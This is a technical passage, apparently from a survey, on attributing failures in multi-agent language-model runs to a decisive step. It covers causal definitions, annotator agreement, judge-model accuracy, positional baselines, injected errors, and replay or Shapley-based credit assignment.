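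The inevitability definition also gives an unhelpful answer for Run F. The agent could have redone both figures at any time before it submitted them, so the formula gives step 9, which is only the submission. The rule about roles gives a more sensible answer, step 3, because nobody had the job of checking the figures and so no recovery could be expected. The recovery definition also gives step 3. But if a developer fixes only the error at step 3, the run will fail again.

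The usual test for whether an event caused an outcome is whether the outcome would have happened without it. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026) gives the example of two arsonists who each drop a match in the same place. If either match alone could have started the fire, neither arsonist passes the test, although both plainly helped to cause the fire.

Halpern and Pearl extended the test to deal with such cases. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) describes a version in which an analyst may hold some events fixed as they actually happened while changing others. A cause is then a minimal set of events whose change would have prevented the outcome. In Run F, that set is steps 3 and 8.

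*AUDITA* (2026) applies this idea to teams of agents and gives each cause a degree of responsibility:

ρ = 1 / (|*X*| + |*W*|)

Here |*X*| is the number of events in the cause and |*W*| is the number held fixed. For Run F, the cause has two events and nothing needs to be held fixed, so the degree is 1/2. In Run E, changing either step 3 or step 7 alone is enough to prevent the failure, so each is a cause with degree 1. These degrees can add up to 2 because they are not shares of the blame. This describes both runs better than a single label does, but the analyst has to test combinations of steps, and a run with 30 steps has 435 pairs.

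Runs like F may be fairly common. Qi and colleagues counted 331 errors that were not the decisive one in their run. The agents repaired 205 of these, and 22 remained but had no effect. The other 104 persisted to the end, about two per run in addition to the decisive error. Correcting one error therefore often leaves others in place, though not all of them would necessarily have caused a failure on their own.

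Some failures have no clear turning point. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* reports that the chance of success dropped sharply in 17 of its 47 runs and fell gradually in the other 30. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) calls a run that fails without a single decisive mistake a "diffuse failure" and excludes such runs from its analysis of first mistakes.

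### An agent that simply stops

Run A raises a different problem because the agent's error was stopping after step 4 without saving its report. None of its actions, from listing the folder at step 1 to stating the correct total at step 4, was wrong.

The correction definition gives step 4 only if stopping counts as an action, because an annotator can then replace it with saving the file. Annotators also need a limit on what can replace an action. Instead of listing the folder at step 1, the agent could have written one long script that found the table, added up the sales and saved the report. That would also have turned the failure into a success, but nobody would say that listing the folder caused the failure. *HPFA* rules out the long script by permitting only replacements of the same granularity as the original action.

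The inevitability definition depends on which continuations count as feasible. The right total was still available when the agent stopped, and a single message asking for the file would probably have produced it, so failure was inevitable only if the end of the run rules out further messages.

| Run | Correction | Inevitability | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| E: the reviewer misses a wrong value | Step 3 | Step 7 | Step 3 or step 7 |
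| F: two independent errors | None | Step 9, or step 3 with the rule about roles | Step 3 |
| A: the agent stops too early | Step 4, if stopping is an action | Step 4, if nobody can resume the run | Step 4 |

### How far people agree

Labelling decisive steps by hand is slow. Barke and colleagues report that annotators took 20 to 24 minutes per run on average, or 42.7 hours for 115 runs.

Chen and colleagues had three annotators with experience in building such systems label the agent and step responsible for each failure. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict. Before any discussion, alpha was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. Agreement on the step was probably lower because two people can blame the same agent but choose different steps. The annotators then discussed the uncertain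 cases until they all agreed, so the published labels include some on which they initially disagreed.

Qi and colleagues also used three annotators, and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which has a similar scale. Kappa was 0.91 on customer-service tasks, where runs averaged 29 steps, and 0.67 on programming tasks, where they averaged 120. Each run's label was the step that at least two of the three annotators chose. For about 8% of the programming runs, no two annotators chose the same step.

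These figures are respectable, but they measure agreement among people following the same instructions. Labels from different teams match less often. Barke and colleagues relabelled 44 runs from Who&When and chose the same step as the original annotators in only 16. In one run where they disagreed, the original annotators chose a mistake that the coordinating agent worked around by handing the work from a web-browsing agent to a file-reading one. Barke and colleagues chose a later step, where an agent invented a file path and the run never recovered.

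Some disagreement may come from gaps in the logs. Who&When records each agent's output but not all of its input. Chen and colleagues judge that in at least 21% of its runs, a developer couldn't reliably attribute the failure from this record. In Run E, for example, an annotator who can't see the reviewer's input can't tell whether the reviewer ignored the sales table or never received it.

One way to avoid relying on human judgment is to cause the failures deliberately. *Who&When Pro* replays the opening of a successful run exactly, then injects an error. This produced 12,326 failed runs in which the location of the error is known from the start. But the errors are artificial, and a run built around one injected error won't resemble Run F.

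### Whether there is one correct step

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that it is wrong to assume each failure has one correct step to blame, because most tasks can be done in more than one way. To call a step a mistake, an analyst has to compare it with what the agent should have done, and competent analysts can have different solutions in mind. For example, a team of agents might answer a question by searching the web or by writing code. Even if two analysts both read the log correctly, one who expects a web search may mark the step where the team starts writing code, while the other accepts the code and marks a later step where it goes wrong. The paper concludes that a benchmark with one right answer per run will reject reasonable answers.

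Three hired experts each annotated the same 289 runs, which took about 346 hours in total. Of the steps that at least one expert marked as a cause of failure, all three marked 16.2%, exactly two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. Disagreement between a pair of experts reached about 60%.

This result isn't directly comparable with the much better agreement in the other studies, because the experts had a different task. They were instructed in writing to judge whether each action was correct and to mark every occurrence of a repeated mistake, not to choose the decisive step. Two experts could agree on which error caused the run to fail and still disagree about many minor ones. The 60% therefore shows that experts differ over which actions count as faulty, but it doesn't measure how often they would disagree about the decisive step.

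In and colleagues are right that different solutions lead to different lists of mistakes, and that a run can have several good answers. But whether a particular correction would have saved the run doesn't depend on which solution the analyst prefers. If a web search would have worked and so would repaired code, then both steps pass the correction test, as steps 3 and 7 do in Run E, and only the convention of taking the earliest makes one of them the answer. A step whose correction would have changed nothing is still a wrong answer, whichever solution the analyst had in mind.

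Another argument for single labels is that a developer has to start somewhere and can't act on eight suspicious steps in one afternoon. In and colleagues partly accept this, since their benchmark, MP-Bench, ranks steps by how many experts marked them and gives the highest priority to those that every expert marked. A ranking is more useful than a single label when the first repair doesn't work. But an error may get three votes because it is easy to see. In Run F, all three experts might notice the wrong year and only one might notice the double counting, but the run will fail until someone fixes both.

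### How often a point of no return exists

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) checked mechanically how many failures have a point of no return. The study used τ-bench, in which an agent serves simulated airline or shop customers. Success depends only on the final state of a database, and each task comes with a reference solution that lists changes that produce the right state.

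After each step of every failed run, they tried to apply the reference changes to the database as the agent had left it at that point. If the changes still work after step 5 but not after step 6, step 6 caused the failure. For example, an agent might cancel the wrong flight, altering a record that the reference changes don't restore. This test applies the inevitability definition but checks only one continuation instead of all feasible ones.

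Only 66 of the 596 failures (11.1%) had a step after which the reference solution would no longer work. The share was 36.4% for the airline tasks and 2.3% for the shop tasks. In the other 530 runs, as in Run A, the agent stopped while the reference solution would still have worked.

These runs came from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that succeeded in only 64 of 660 attempts, so the figure shouldn't be taken as typical. Naagarajan and Streif found very different shares elsewhere:

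| Tasks | Agent's model | Failures checked | Share with a verified step |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline | Llama-3.1-8B | 154 | 36.4% |
| τ-bench, shop | Llama-3.1-8B | 442 | 2.3% |
| τ²-bench, shop | GPT-4.1 | 60 | 63.3% |
| τ²-bench, telecoms | GPT-4.1 | 199 | 87.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified, programming | CoderForge-32B | 198 | 7.6% |

The share can differ between models even when the tasks stay the same. In a separate set of airline runs, it was 35.3% for Llama-3.1-8B and zero for Mistral-24B.

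The rate also depends on what is measured. For the programming tasks, the 7.6% is the share of runs in which the agent's changes stopped the reference repair from passing the tests. In 52.4% of runs, the repair could no longer be inserted into the agent's version of the code. An agent that rewrites the faulty lines may make the reference repair impossible to insert, even though the problem is no harder to fix.

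This also means that a verified step doesn't always make success impossible. The agent that cancelled the wrong flight might have been able to book it again, even though the reference solution doesn't include that route. But if the reference solution still works, success was certainly possible. So 66 is more likely to be too high than too low as a count of τ-bench runs in which success became impossible.

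The remaining 530 failures still have causes. In one shop run, the agent tried to exchange an order using a made-up order number. The system replied that no such order existed, and the agent soon gave up. Nothing in the database had changed, so the replay check finds no decisive step. Under the correction definition, using the made-up number is an obvious candidate, because looking up the real one might well have saved the run.

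For runs like this, Naagarajan and Streif label the step where the agent gave up, which is either the step where it handed the customer to a human or its last tool call. They say this is a convention. Because that step comes at or near the end of the run, a program can often match the label by always choosing the last step.

The label accurately shows where the agent stopped but gives little information about why. In one airline run, the agent looked up a customer's details and then transferred the customer to a human without trying to change the reservation. That run gets the same kind of label as the one in which the agent did try, but with an invented order number. Grouping the 530 failures by labelled step would put both runs in one large group of agents that gave up, without showing how many weaknesses the group contains.

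## Finding the responsible step by reading the record

The easiest way to look for a decisive step is to give the log to a language model and ask which step caused the failure. Researchers call a model in this role a judge. A judge doesn't need the original environment, so it also works on old runs. Researchers test a judge by comparing its answers with existing labels. Step accuracy is the share of runs in which it identifies the exact labelled step, and agent accuracy is the share in which it identifies the labelled agent.

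### Three ways to read a log

The 2025 Who&When paper tested three procedures. In the all-at-once procedure, the judge reads the whole log and identifies the responsible agent and step. In the step-by-step procedure, the judge reads the first step and checks whether it contains the mistake. If not, it gets the first two steps, then the first three, and stops at the first step it judges to be the mistake. In binary search, the judge picks the half of the log that contains the mistake, then repeats this within that half until one step remains.

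The costs differ considerably. For a log of 30 steps with the mistake at the end:

| Procedure | Calls to the judge | Steps read in total | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 1 | 30 | The judge overlooks a detail in a long text |
| Step by step | 30 | 465 | A harmless early slip ends the search |
| Binary search | 5 | About 60 | One wrong choice discards the right half |

The step-by-step judge isn't given later steps, so it can't tell whether the agent will repair a mistake. Binary search includes later steps, but its errors accumulate. If each choice is right 80% of the time, five choices in a row are all right only 33% of the time.

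The best results in 2025 were 53.5% accuracy in identifying the responsible agent and 14.2% in identifying the responsible step. Reading the whole record at once worked best for finding the agent, while reading it step by step worked best for finding the step. An agent may act many times in a run, so a judge can blame the right agent without finding the right step.

These scores also depend on seemingly minor details of the code. Naagarajan and Streif reran the published code with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on the part of Who&When with automatically generated teams. The all-at-once procedure scored 15.1%, close to the published 12.5%, but the step-by-step procedure scored 4.0%, compared with the published 25.5%. The step-by-step score fell because the code accepts a "yes" only if the reply begins with a fixed phrase, and the small model often answered in another format or flagged nothing.

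### Accuracy on natural failures

Newer models do much better without any special method. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several on both parts of Who&When. On the automatically generated part, where logs average 9 steps, GPT-5.6 Terra found the labelled step in 52.4% of runs and Claude Opus 5 in 50.8%. On the hand-crafted part, where logs average 29 steps, both reached 35.7%, and the older Opus 4.8 reached 39.3%. These percentages are consistent with test sets of 63 and 28 runs, so the difference between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 is one run.

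Raj and colleagues tested two models on three collections of natural failures, meaning failures that nobody caused on purpose. These are the scores after a single pass:

| Collection | Runs | Median length of log, in tokens | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, automatically generated part | 126 | 2,400 | 51.6% | 37.3% |
| AgentRx, shop tasks | 29 | 7,200 | 31.0% | 41.4% |
| TELBench, web research | 33 | 39,000 | 18.2% | 9.1% |

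The lowest scores are on the longest logs, although the collections also differ in their tasks and in what counts as the right answer. In TELBench, for example, the right answer is the first harmful passage. On Who&When, the judge also receives the correct answer to the task, which a developer often won't have.

Steps labelled with about 50% accuracy are a poor basis for grouping failures. If two runs fail because of the same weakness, and the judge has an independent 50% chance of locating each error, it will locate both only 25% of the time. In the other 75% of cases, a program that compares the labelled steps will be using at least one wrong step.

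Adding a second judge provides only a limited check. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* had four leading models mark the first mistakes in programming runs, using instructions called the Traverse rubric. Judges from different model families chose the same step in only 21 of 57 cases. The two newest judges also marked mistakes in 8 of 10 and 10 of 10 successful runs. Some of those mistakes may have been real, since agents often recover from errors, but if a judge finds a mistake in nearly every successful run, finding one in a failed run doesn't show that it caused the failure.

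One remedy is to give the judge fewer steps to choose from. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes DuoTrace, which selects candidate steps and removes irrelevant detail while keeping the context in which each agent was called. DuoTrace raised the step accuracy of an existing method, CORRECT, by 8.1 percentage points to 50.0%.

### Constraints and violation logs

Barke and colleagues have a program check the run before a judge decides. Their system, AgentRx, creates constraints, which are rules for the run that a program can test. It checks them at each step and records any violation, with the evidence, in a separate log. The judge then uses this log to choose the decisive step and a failure category.

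For the shop agent that tried to exchange an order using a made-up number, a suitable constraint would be that every order number in a tool call must already have appeared in a customer's message or a tool's output. The exchange request violates this constraint. The violation log can show the number and that it had no earlier source, so the judge no longer has to notice it among thousands of words.

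A violation isn't necessarily the root cause, because the agent may have fixed it. AgentRx instructs the judge to go through the failures in order and look ahead from each one for evidence that the agent recovered. The judge picks the first failure the agent didn't recover from as the root cause.

Constraints can also detect omissions, such as the missing save in Run A, much like the checks that Taxi's users write by hand. AgentRx generates its own constraints, but it can still miss one that matters. A constraint that is too strict will fill the log with harmless violations, and the judge must then find the cause among these false alarms.

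### Comparing many runs of the same task

If an agent sometimes passes a task, a developer can run the task many times and look for actions that mostly occur in failed runs. Software testers call this spectrum analysis and use it to find faulty lines of code. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) lists a 2025 paper that applies it to teams of agents.

A common formula in software testing, named after the biologist Ochiai, scores an action as

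suspiciousness = *f* / √(*F* · (*f* + *p*))

where *F* is the number of failed runs, *f* is the number of failed runs containing the action, and *p* is the number of successful runs containing it. In an invented example, the sales task fails in 4 of 10 runs. The agent retyped the total by hand in all four failures and in one success, which gives 4/√(4 × 5), or 0.89. It opened the sales table in all ten runs, which gives 4/√(4 × 10), or 0.63. Retyping the total is therefore the better suspect.

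The score measures association, so consequences of an error can score as highly as the error itself. If the agent apologises only after making a mistake, apologising will score highly. The method also needs a mixture of successes and failures. If all ten runs fail, every action they share gets the maximum score of 1. To detect a missing save, the program would have to count "did not write a file" as a feature. It would also need to recognise the same action described in different words, which again requires deciding when two things are the same.

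### A set of candidates

A judge could return a set of steps instead of one. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for sizing this set so that it contains the labelled step at a stated rate, such as 90%.

The method requires a judge that scores each step, with lower scores for more likely culprits, and a collection of labelled runs that the judge was not trained on. Suppose there are 99 such runs and the permitted error rate is 10%. The analyst takes the judge's score for the step labelled as the culprit in each run, sorts the 99 scores from lowest to highest, and uses the 90th as the threshold. For a new run, the set contains every step that scores at or below the threshold. In general, with *n* labelled runs and a permitted error rate α, the threshold is the score at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

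If the new run comes from the same population as the labelled ones, the set will contain the labelled step at least 90% of the time on average. This holds no matter how bad the judge is, but a bad judge produces large sets. A set of 26 steps from a 30-step run would save a developer almost no reading.

The guarantee can fail if the agent, the harness or the mix of tasks changes after calibration. It also applies to the step that annotators labeled, so if they tended to choose the symptom instead of the cause, the sets will reliably contain the symptom.

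### Signals inside the judging model

Zheng and colleagues tested whether a judge's internal calculations contain more information about the decisive step than its answer does. A language model represents the log it reads as long lists of numbers. The researchers recorded these numbers at the end of each step and trained a probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of them, to give the labelled step the highest score.

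In tests on seven small open models, each model's best prompting method found the labelled step in 11% to 24% of runs on the automatically generated part of Who&When, while the probes found it in 37% to 48%. For Qwen 7B, for example, accuracy was 14.3% with prompting and 47.6% with probes. On the hand-crafted part, prompting found the step in 4% to 18% of runs and the probes found it in 18% to 29%.

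Zheng and colleagues call this a "knows-but-won't-say gap". To bring the information into the models' answers, they looked for attention heads, small components that weight earlier text, that tended to focus on the labelled step. A vote among up to five of these heads selects a step, and a method called grafting pushes the model's answer towards it. On the automatically generated part, grafting reached 22% to 38%, which was better than prompting for every model but usually worse than the probe.

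The comparison doesn't fully support the name given to the gap. Unlike the prompted models, the probes were trained on labelled runs from the same benchmark, so some of the improvement may come from learning the annotators' habits or which agents tend to be at fault. Grafting uses labels to select the attention heads, though it doesn't use a label for the run it is judging. A fairer test would give the prompted model the same examples.

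Naagarajan and Streif instead measured how far the agent's internal state at each step was from the average in successful runs. This detected failed runs fairly well. Given one failed and one successful run, it ranked the failed one as more suspicious about 79% of the time. Locating the responsible step was harder. With Llama-3.1-8B as the agent, the most unusual step was the one labelled as responsible in 53% of the failed airline runs and 12% of the failed shop runs.

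### Creating failures with known causes

Trained judges need many labelled runs, and labelling by hand is slow. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) produced more than 2,000 labels automatically in two ways.

For each failed run, a language model received the log, any error messages and the correct solution. Starting at the first step, it proposed a small correction, and the system continued the run from there. If the run still failed, the model tried the next step. The first step whose correction led to success was labeled as decisive, following the correction definition. Because the procedure stops at the first success, it may label too early a step when an agent sometimes succeeds by luck. If each continuation has a 10% chance of passing even when the correction is useless, ten attempts have a 65% chance of producing at least one success.

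For runs that had succeeded, the system corrupted the action at a random step and continued from there. If the run then failed, the system labeled that step as responsible. *AgenTracer* used both kinds of example to train an 8-billion-parameter model, rewarding it for identifying the right step and the right agent. The model beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by up to 18 percentage points on Who&When.

*Who&When Pro* is much larger, with 12,326 injected failures. According to *ReCast*, the collection keeps a run only if the injection turned a success into a failure. The runs come from 26 benchmarks and 15 agent frameworks and cover 18 kinds of error. About half are text runs, and the rest involve images or video.

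*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) reports how often three models found the injected error in one group of 311 text runs, in which an agent called ALFAgent moves objects around a simulated home. GPT-4.1 found it 58.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 57.2% and OpenAI's o3 56.3%. Xu and Gao also found a much simpler way to get the right answer. On Who&When Pro as a whole, *RecordRoute* (2026), a method trained on labelled failures, outscored the other methods in its comparison on all four measures.

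### Whether injected errors resemble natural ones

Xu and Gao built a classifier that scores each step on its own by the words it contains. It can't compare a step with the task or with earlier steps, so it can't check, for instance, whether the agent found a book before announcing that the book was ready. It still chose the injected error in all 311 ALFAgent runs. In 3,276 runs by another agent, smolagents, it was right 95.2% of the time using only the agent's written reasoning.

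The ALFAgent runs contained an even simpler clue. The injection procedure adds an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step and then resumes the run, but the resumed steps contain no written reasoning. A rule that picks the last step with any reasoning, whatever its content, therefore identified the responsible step 99.7% of the time.

Models trained on these labels depended on that clue. Xu and Gao trained two small judges on ALFAgent runs, and both scored at least 99.7%, about 41 points above GPT-4.1. They then filled the empty reasoning fields after the error with plausible text about the task, leaving the error in place. The trained judges' scores then fell by 31 to 99 points. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no such training, lost 4 and 9 points.

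To compare injected and natural errors more directly, Xu and Gao used AFTraj, a collection that contains both. Judges see each run one step at a time and must raise an alarm at the labelled step:

| Method | 108 injected errors | 55 natural errors | All 163 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier reading one step's words | 65.7% | 20.0% | 50.3% |
| Probe on a small model's internal state | 77.8% | 30.9% | 62.0% |
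| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 54.5% | 50.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63.9% | 54.5% | 60.7% |

The word classifier and GPT-4.1 have the same total but very different strengths. The probe comes first overall only because about two thirds of the errors are injected. If that share were below 63%, DeepSeek V4 Pro would come first.

But the injected and natural failures also differ in their tasks. Every coding failure in AFTraj is injected, while most of the natural failures are in tasks where the agent uses tools. Among the 68 tool-use failures, the word classifier's advantage on injected errors shrinks from 46 points to about 13, and the sample is too small to rule out that the true difference is zero. A larger test on 468 tool-use failures compared this kind of classifier with one that used only structural features, such as a step's position and length. The words helped with injected errors but not with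 natural ones, which suggests that injection leaves recognisable traces in the text.

Injected errors are still useful for testing whether a judge can find a known fault, especially if researchers check for clues like the missing reasoning. They are weaker evidence of how well the judge will handle natural failures. Who&When Pro runs are also short, averaging 7.5 steps according to Raj and colleagues.

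### Making the judge keep reading

In very long logs, judges may settle on an explanation before they have seen all the evidence. Raj and colleagues designed Continual Search in 2026 to prevent this. The judge has tools for opening and searching files, and first makes a diagnosis in the usual way. It then gets three more turns in the same conversation. For logs stored as many separate files, these work as follows:

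1. On the second turn, the judge starts again from the beginning, derives a new diagnosis and keeps whichever of the two has better evidence.
2. On the third, it receives a list of the files it hasn't opened and must read them all. It may change its answer only to an earlier cause, and only with an exact quotation as support.
3. On the fourth, it opens anything that remains and gives a final answer under the same rule.

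The control condition, called Passive Continuation, also has three extra turns, but each one merely asks the judge to reconsider and verify its answer.

They tested both methods on MegaRCA-Mix, their collection of 50 failed runs with a median length of 286,000 tokens. Besides the trajectory, each record includes configuration files, system logs and the checker's output. The score is F1, which combines precision and recall. Here it measures whether the judge chose the right category of failure, not whether it found the right step.

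| Judge | First answer | After passive reconsideration | After Continual Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 0.471 | 0.479 | 0.608 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.356 | 0.569 | 0.569 |

The instruction to open more files seems to matter for Opus 4.8. It had looked at 70.5% of the relevant artifacts after its first answer, 75.6% after passive reconsideration and 98.5% after Continual Search. In one run, it first concluded that the agent had given up too early while waiting for a reply. After opening a configuration file and a console log, it found that the agent had waited for the full period and that the simulated environment had never responded. GPT-5.5 improved just as much when asked only to reconsider, so its gain isn't evidence that the more detailed instructions helped.

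Fifty runs is a small sample, but Opus 4.8 also improved on TRAIL, a collection of 148 long logs with several labelled errors each, where Continual Search beat passive reconsideration in all four repetitions. Continual Search cost $3.43 per log, compared with $1.59 for a single answer. A majority vote among four separate answers cost $6.52 and scored worse than the single answer, perhaps because all four can miss the same file.

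More turns don't completely solve the problem of long logs. Continual Search did not improve Opus 4.8's score on the largest third of the logs in MegaRCA-Mix and TELBench.

On short logs, the extra turns lowered accuracy. GPT-5.5's step accuracy fell from 51.6% to 43.7% on Who&When and from 31.0% to 24.1% on AgentRx, a drop from nine correct answers to seven. Opus 4.8 lost a few points on each. Raj and colleagues explain that the judge had already read nearly the whole log, so the later turns gave it no new evidence. Repeated challenges pushed it to change its answers, and some of the answers it dropped were correct.

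The rule that the judge can only move to an earlier step on the third and fourth turns may have contributed, since any change makes the answer wrong if it was already right. The short-log prompts also differ from those for separate files by asking the judge to re-examine each candidate mistake. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of length. Still, it makes sense to use extra turns only when the judge has left part of the record unread.

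### Always naming the last step

Naagarajan and Streif raise a more basic objection to accuracy scores. A rule that always names the last step as responsible can score well without using anything in the record. On three sets of τ-bench failures, this rule was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time, and it beat every judge and detector they tested on those sets.

These figures largely reflect how the runs were labelled. In most runs, the label marked the point where the agent gave up, but judges often looked for an earlier cause. When Naagarajan and Streif told one judge about this convention, its accuracy on one airline set rose from 41% to 85%. The judge's original answers may have been more useful to a developer than the labels.

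The rule does much worse on other sets of failures. It scored 15% on airline runs by a Qwen agent, which more often made harmful changes to the database. On 38 failures whose responsible step was verified by replay, the best positional rule scored 44%, and random guessing scored 42.5% because many of these runs are very short. The range from 67% to 96% therefore describes sets in which agents often gave up, not agent failures in general.

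To correct for position, Naagarajan and Streif calculate how much better a method does than the best simple rule:

*L* = Acc(*f*) − *A*ₚₒₛ

Here Acc(*f*) is the step accuracy of method *f*, and *A*ₚₒₛ is the highest accuracy achieved by always naming the first, the middle or the last step. The result is called positional lift. The best of these three rules is also chosen on a random half of the runs and scored on the other half, so that the same runs aren't used for both, and the scores are averaged over many such splits.

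Suppose a benchmark has 100 failed runs. Always naming the first step is right in 15 of them, the middle step in 10 and the last step in 40. A judge that is right in 52 runs has a lift of 0.52 − 0.40 = 0.12 over the best of these rules. On another benchmark, the best simple rule is right in 10 of 100 runs and a second judge in 35, so the second judge has a larger lift, 0.25, despite its lower accuracy.

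Naagarajan and Streif applied this correction to published Who&When results. Of the three rules, naming the first step did best on the automatically generated part, where it was right 15.9% of the time. Naming the last step did best on the hand-crafted part, where it was right 12.1% of the time.

| Method | Part of Who&When | Step accuracy | Lift | Clear advantage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAFFLES | Automatic | 51.6% | +0.357 | Yes |
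| AgenTracer, given the correct answer | Automatic | 42.9% | +0.270 | Yes |
| CORRECT | Automatic | 38.1% | +0.222 | Yes |
| AgenTracer, not given the answer | Automatic | 37.3% | +0.214 | Yes |
| Best original procedure | Automatic | 25.4% | +0.095 | No |
| CHIEF | Hand-crafted | 29.3% | +0.172 | Yes |
| RAFFLES | Hand-crafted | 27.6% | +0.155 | Yes |
| AgenTracer | Hand-crafted | 20.7% | +0.086 | No |
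| CORRECT | Hand-crafted | 17.2% | +0.051 | No |
| Best original procedure | Hand-crafted | 8.6% | −0.034 | No |

A "yes" means the 95% interval for the lift stays above zero. RAFFLES is the only method with a clear advantage on both parts. It has one model judge the run and another evaluate the first model's reasoning, and it repeats the process as needed. CHIEF builds a graph of how steps depend on one another, according to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026).

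The lift also depends on which rules are in the comparison. On the automatically generated part, always naming the *second* step is right 26.0% of the time, which beats the best original procedure without using the record at all. RAFFLES, AgenTracer and CORRECT still score higher than this rule. The probes from Zheng and colleagues do too, with a lowest score of 36.5%, but all seven of their small models scored below 26.0% when simply prompted. The comparison with their results is approximate because their study used a smaller set of test runs and didn't report a positional rule.

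Similar shortcuts exist for naming agents. Xu and Gao found that blaming every agent in a conversation scored 49.2% on one common measure, while GPT-4.1 scored 50.0%. The measure gives partial credit for lists that mix responsible agents with others. When an answer had to name exactly the responsible agents, GPT-4.1 scored 20.7% and blaming every agent scored 1.5%.

The last-step rule loses its advantage when diagnoses are scored by whether they help to repair the run. Choosing the last step is a disadvantage in *ReplayRCA* (2026), which scores diagnoses this way, and GPT-6.1 Sol chose it for only 23% of the failures.

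## Testing a suspected cause by replaying the run

A judge that attributes a failure to step 3 is predicting that the run would have succeeded if the agent had acted correctly there. An analyst who can restore the environment can test that prediction by returning everything to its state just before step 3, changing one thing, and letting the same agent continue without help. The checker then decides whether the new run succeeded.

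To test whether the missing save caused Run A to fail, the analyst would restore the sandbox and conversation as they stood after step 3, then replace the agent's final message with an action that writes the total to report.md. If the agent then finishes and passes, the diagnosis has some support.

A run can be restored by loading a snapshot, which is a saved copy of the files, databases and conversation at a given step, or by repeating the recorded actions from the beginning. *ReplayRCA* repeats the actions and continues only if every observation matches the original exactly. SymTrace, a tool described in *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026), restarts the agents but answers their requests with recorded replies from the models and tools until the chosen step, where live execution resumes.

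### What to change

The most direct test replaces the suspected action with a better one. Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, have a language model propose three small corrections for each step of a failed run. If *R*₁(*t*), *R*₂(*t*) and *R*₃(*t*) are the runs that follow from the three corrections at step *t*, and *S* is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the step's causal responsibility score is

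CRS(*t*) = max { *S*(*R*₁(*t*)), *S*(*R*₂(*t*)), *S*(*R*₃(*t*)) }

One success in three attempts is therefore enough to hold a step responsible. Bonagiri and colleagues report repairs for 555 of 1,299 failed runs, but 181 of these come from web-research tasks, where a language model judged whether the corrected run would have succeeded and nobody reran it. The model that proposed the corrections also saw the right answer to the task. Withholding that answer lowered the result by 21 percentage points on one of the web-research sets.

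*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a method in which the agent chooses again at the same step, with the same information and no correction. A language model's output is partly random, so the agent may act differently. If the failure occurs much less often across many repetitions, the choice at that step mattered.

This kind of resampling can miss the most important weaknesses. If the agent in Run A always stops without saving after it finishes a computation, letting it choose again at step 4 will produce the same failure every time, and the step will seem to have no effect. Replacing the action would expose the error. Resampling works better for finding steps where the agent made a mistake it usually avoids.

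Analysts can also edit the instructions an agent receives. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies teams in which a coordinating agent writes a plan and sends messages to the others. It splits a failed run into "trials", each beginning with a new plan, and edits a plan or message in each trial. The agents then continue from the edit three times. The diagnosis counts as validated if at least two continuations succeed. The diagnosis counts as refuted if the agents carried out the edit at least twice but got hardly any closer to a solution.

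Of 99 edited trials on one set of web-research tasks, 57 were inconclusive, 21 refuted the diagnosis, 16 validated it and 5 partly validated it. One refuted diagnosis was that a browsing agent had failed to find a data file. The edited instruction was to open the file, which the agent had already done, and the run failed again. In one inconclusive trial, the edited instruction was to jump to the end of an article, but the agent had no tool for that and scrolled down one page. Adding such a tool and improving PDF handling allowed DoVer to repair three cases that had been inconclusive.

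A test that looks only at the final outcome can also reject a correct diagnosis. Run F, for example, has two independent errors and still fails after either one is corrected. DoVer's category for partial progress can catch some of these cases, but it requires a list of the intermediate results that a correct run should reach.

### Sharing the credit between two steps

Run E failed only because the analyst agent copied the wrong total at step 3 and the reviewer then approved it at step 7 without opening the table. Suppose that each agent would repeat its mistake 30% of the time if its step were rerun, and that a reviewer who opens the table always gets the total corrected.

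Resampling the analyst agent's choice at step 3 also resamples the reviewer's action at step 7, because the replay regenerates everything after the change. The run then fails only if both agents go wrong, which happens 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. But resampling a harmless action at step 1 also gives a 9% failure rate, because it regenerates steps 3 and 7 too. A large drop in the failure rate therefore doesn't show that the resampled step was at fault.

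Shah deals with this by choosing the latest step where resampling still makes a measurable difference. Resampling step 7 lowers the failure rate from 100% to 30%. Step 8 is a program that publishes whatever it receives, so repeating it changes nothing. The rule therefore selects step 7, which belongs to the reviewer, and leaves out the analyst agent.

Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, give credit to both. The calculation uses the failure rate for each combination of original actions:

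| Original actions kept | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Neither | 9% |
| Only the analyst agent's wrong total | 30% |
| Only the reviewer's careless approval | 30% |
| Both | 100% |

We start with neither action in the run and restore them one at a time. Restoring the wrong total first raises the failure rate from 9% to 30%, or 21 points. Restoring it after the careless approval raises the rate from 30% to 100%, or 70 points. The wrong total's average effect is therefore 45.5 points, and so is the approval's. Together the two actions account for the 91-point difference between 9% and 100%. If we had instead measured each action with the other always in place, both would have scored 70 points, for an impossible sum of 140.

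Shah tested the method on an artificial three-step model that fails only if two particular steps both go wrong. The estimated shares were 0.44 and 0.45 for those steps and about 0 for the third. They added up to 0.909, compared with an exact value of 0.91.

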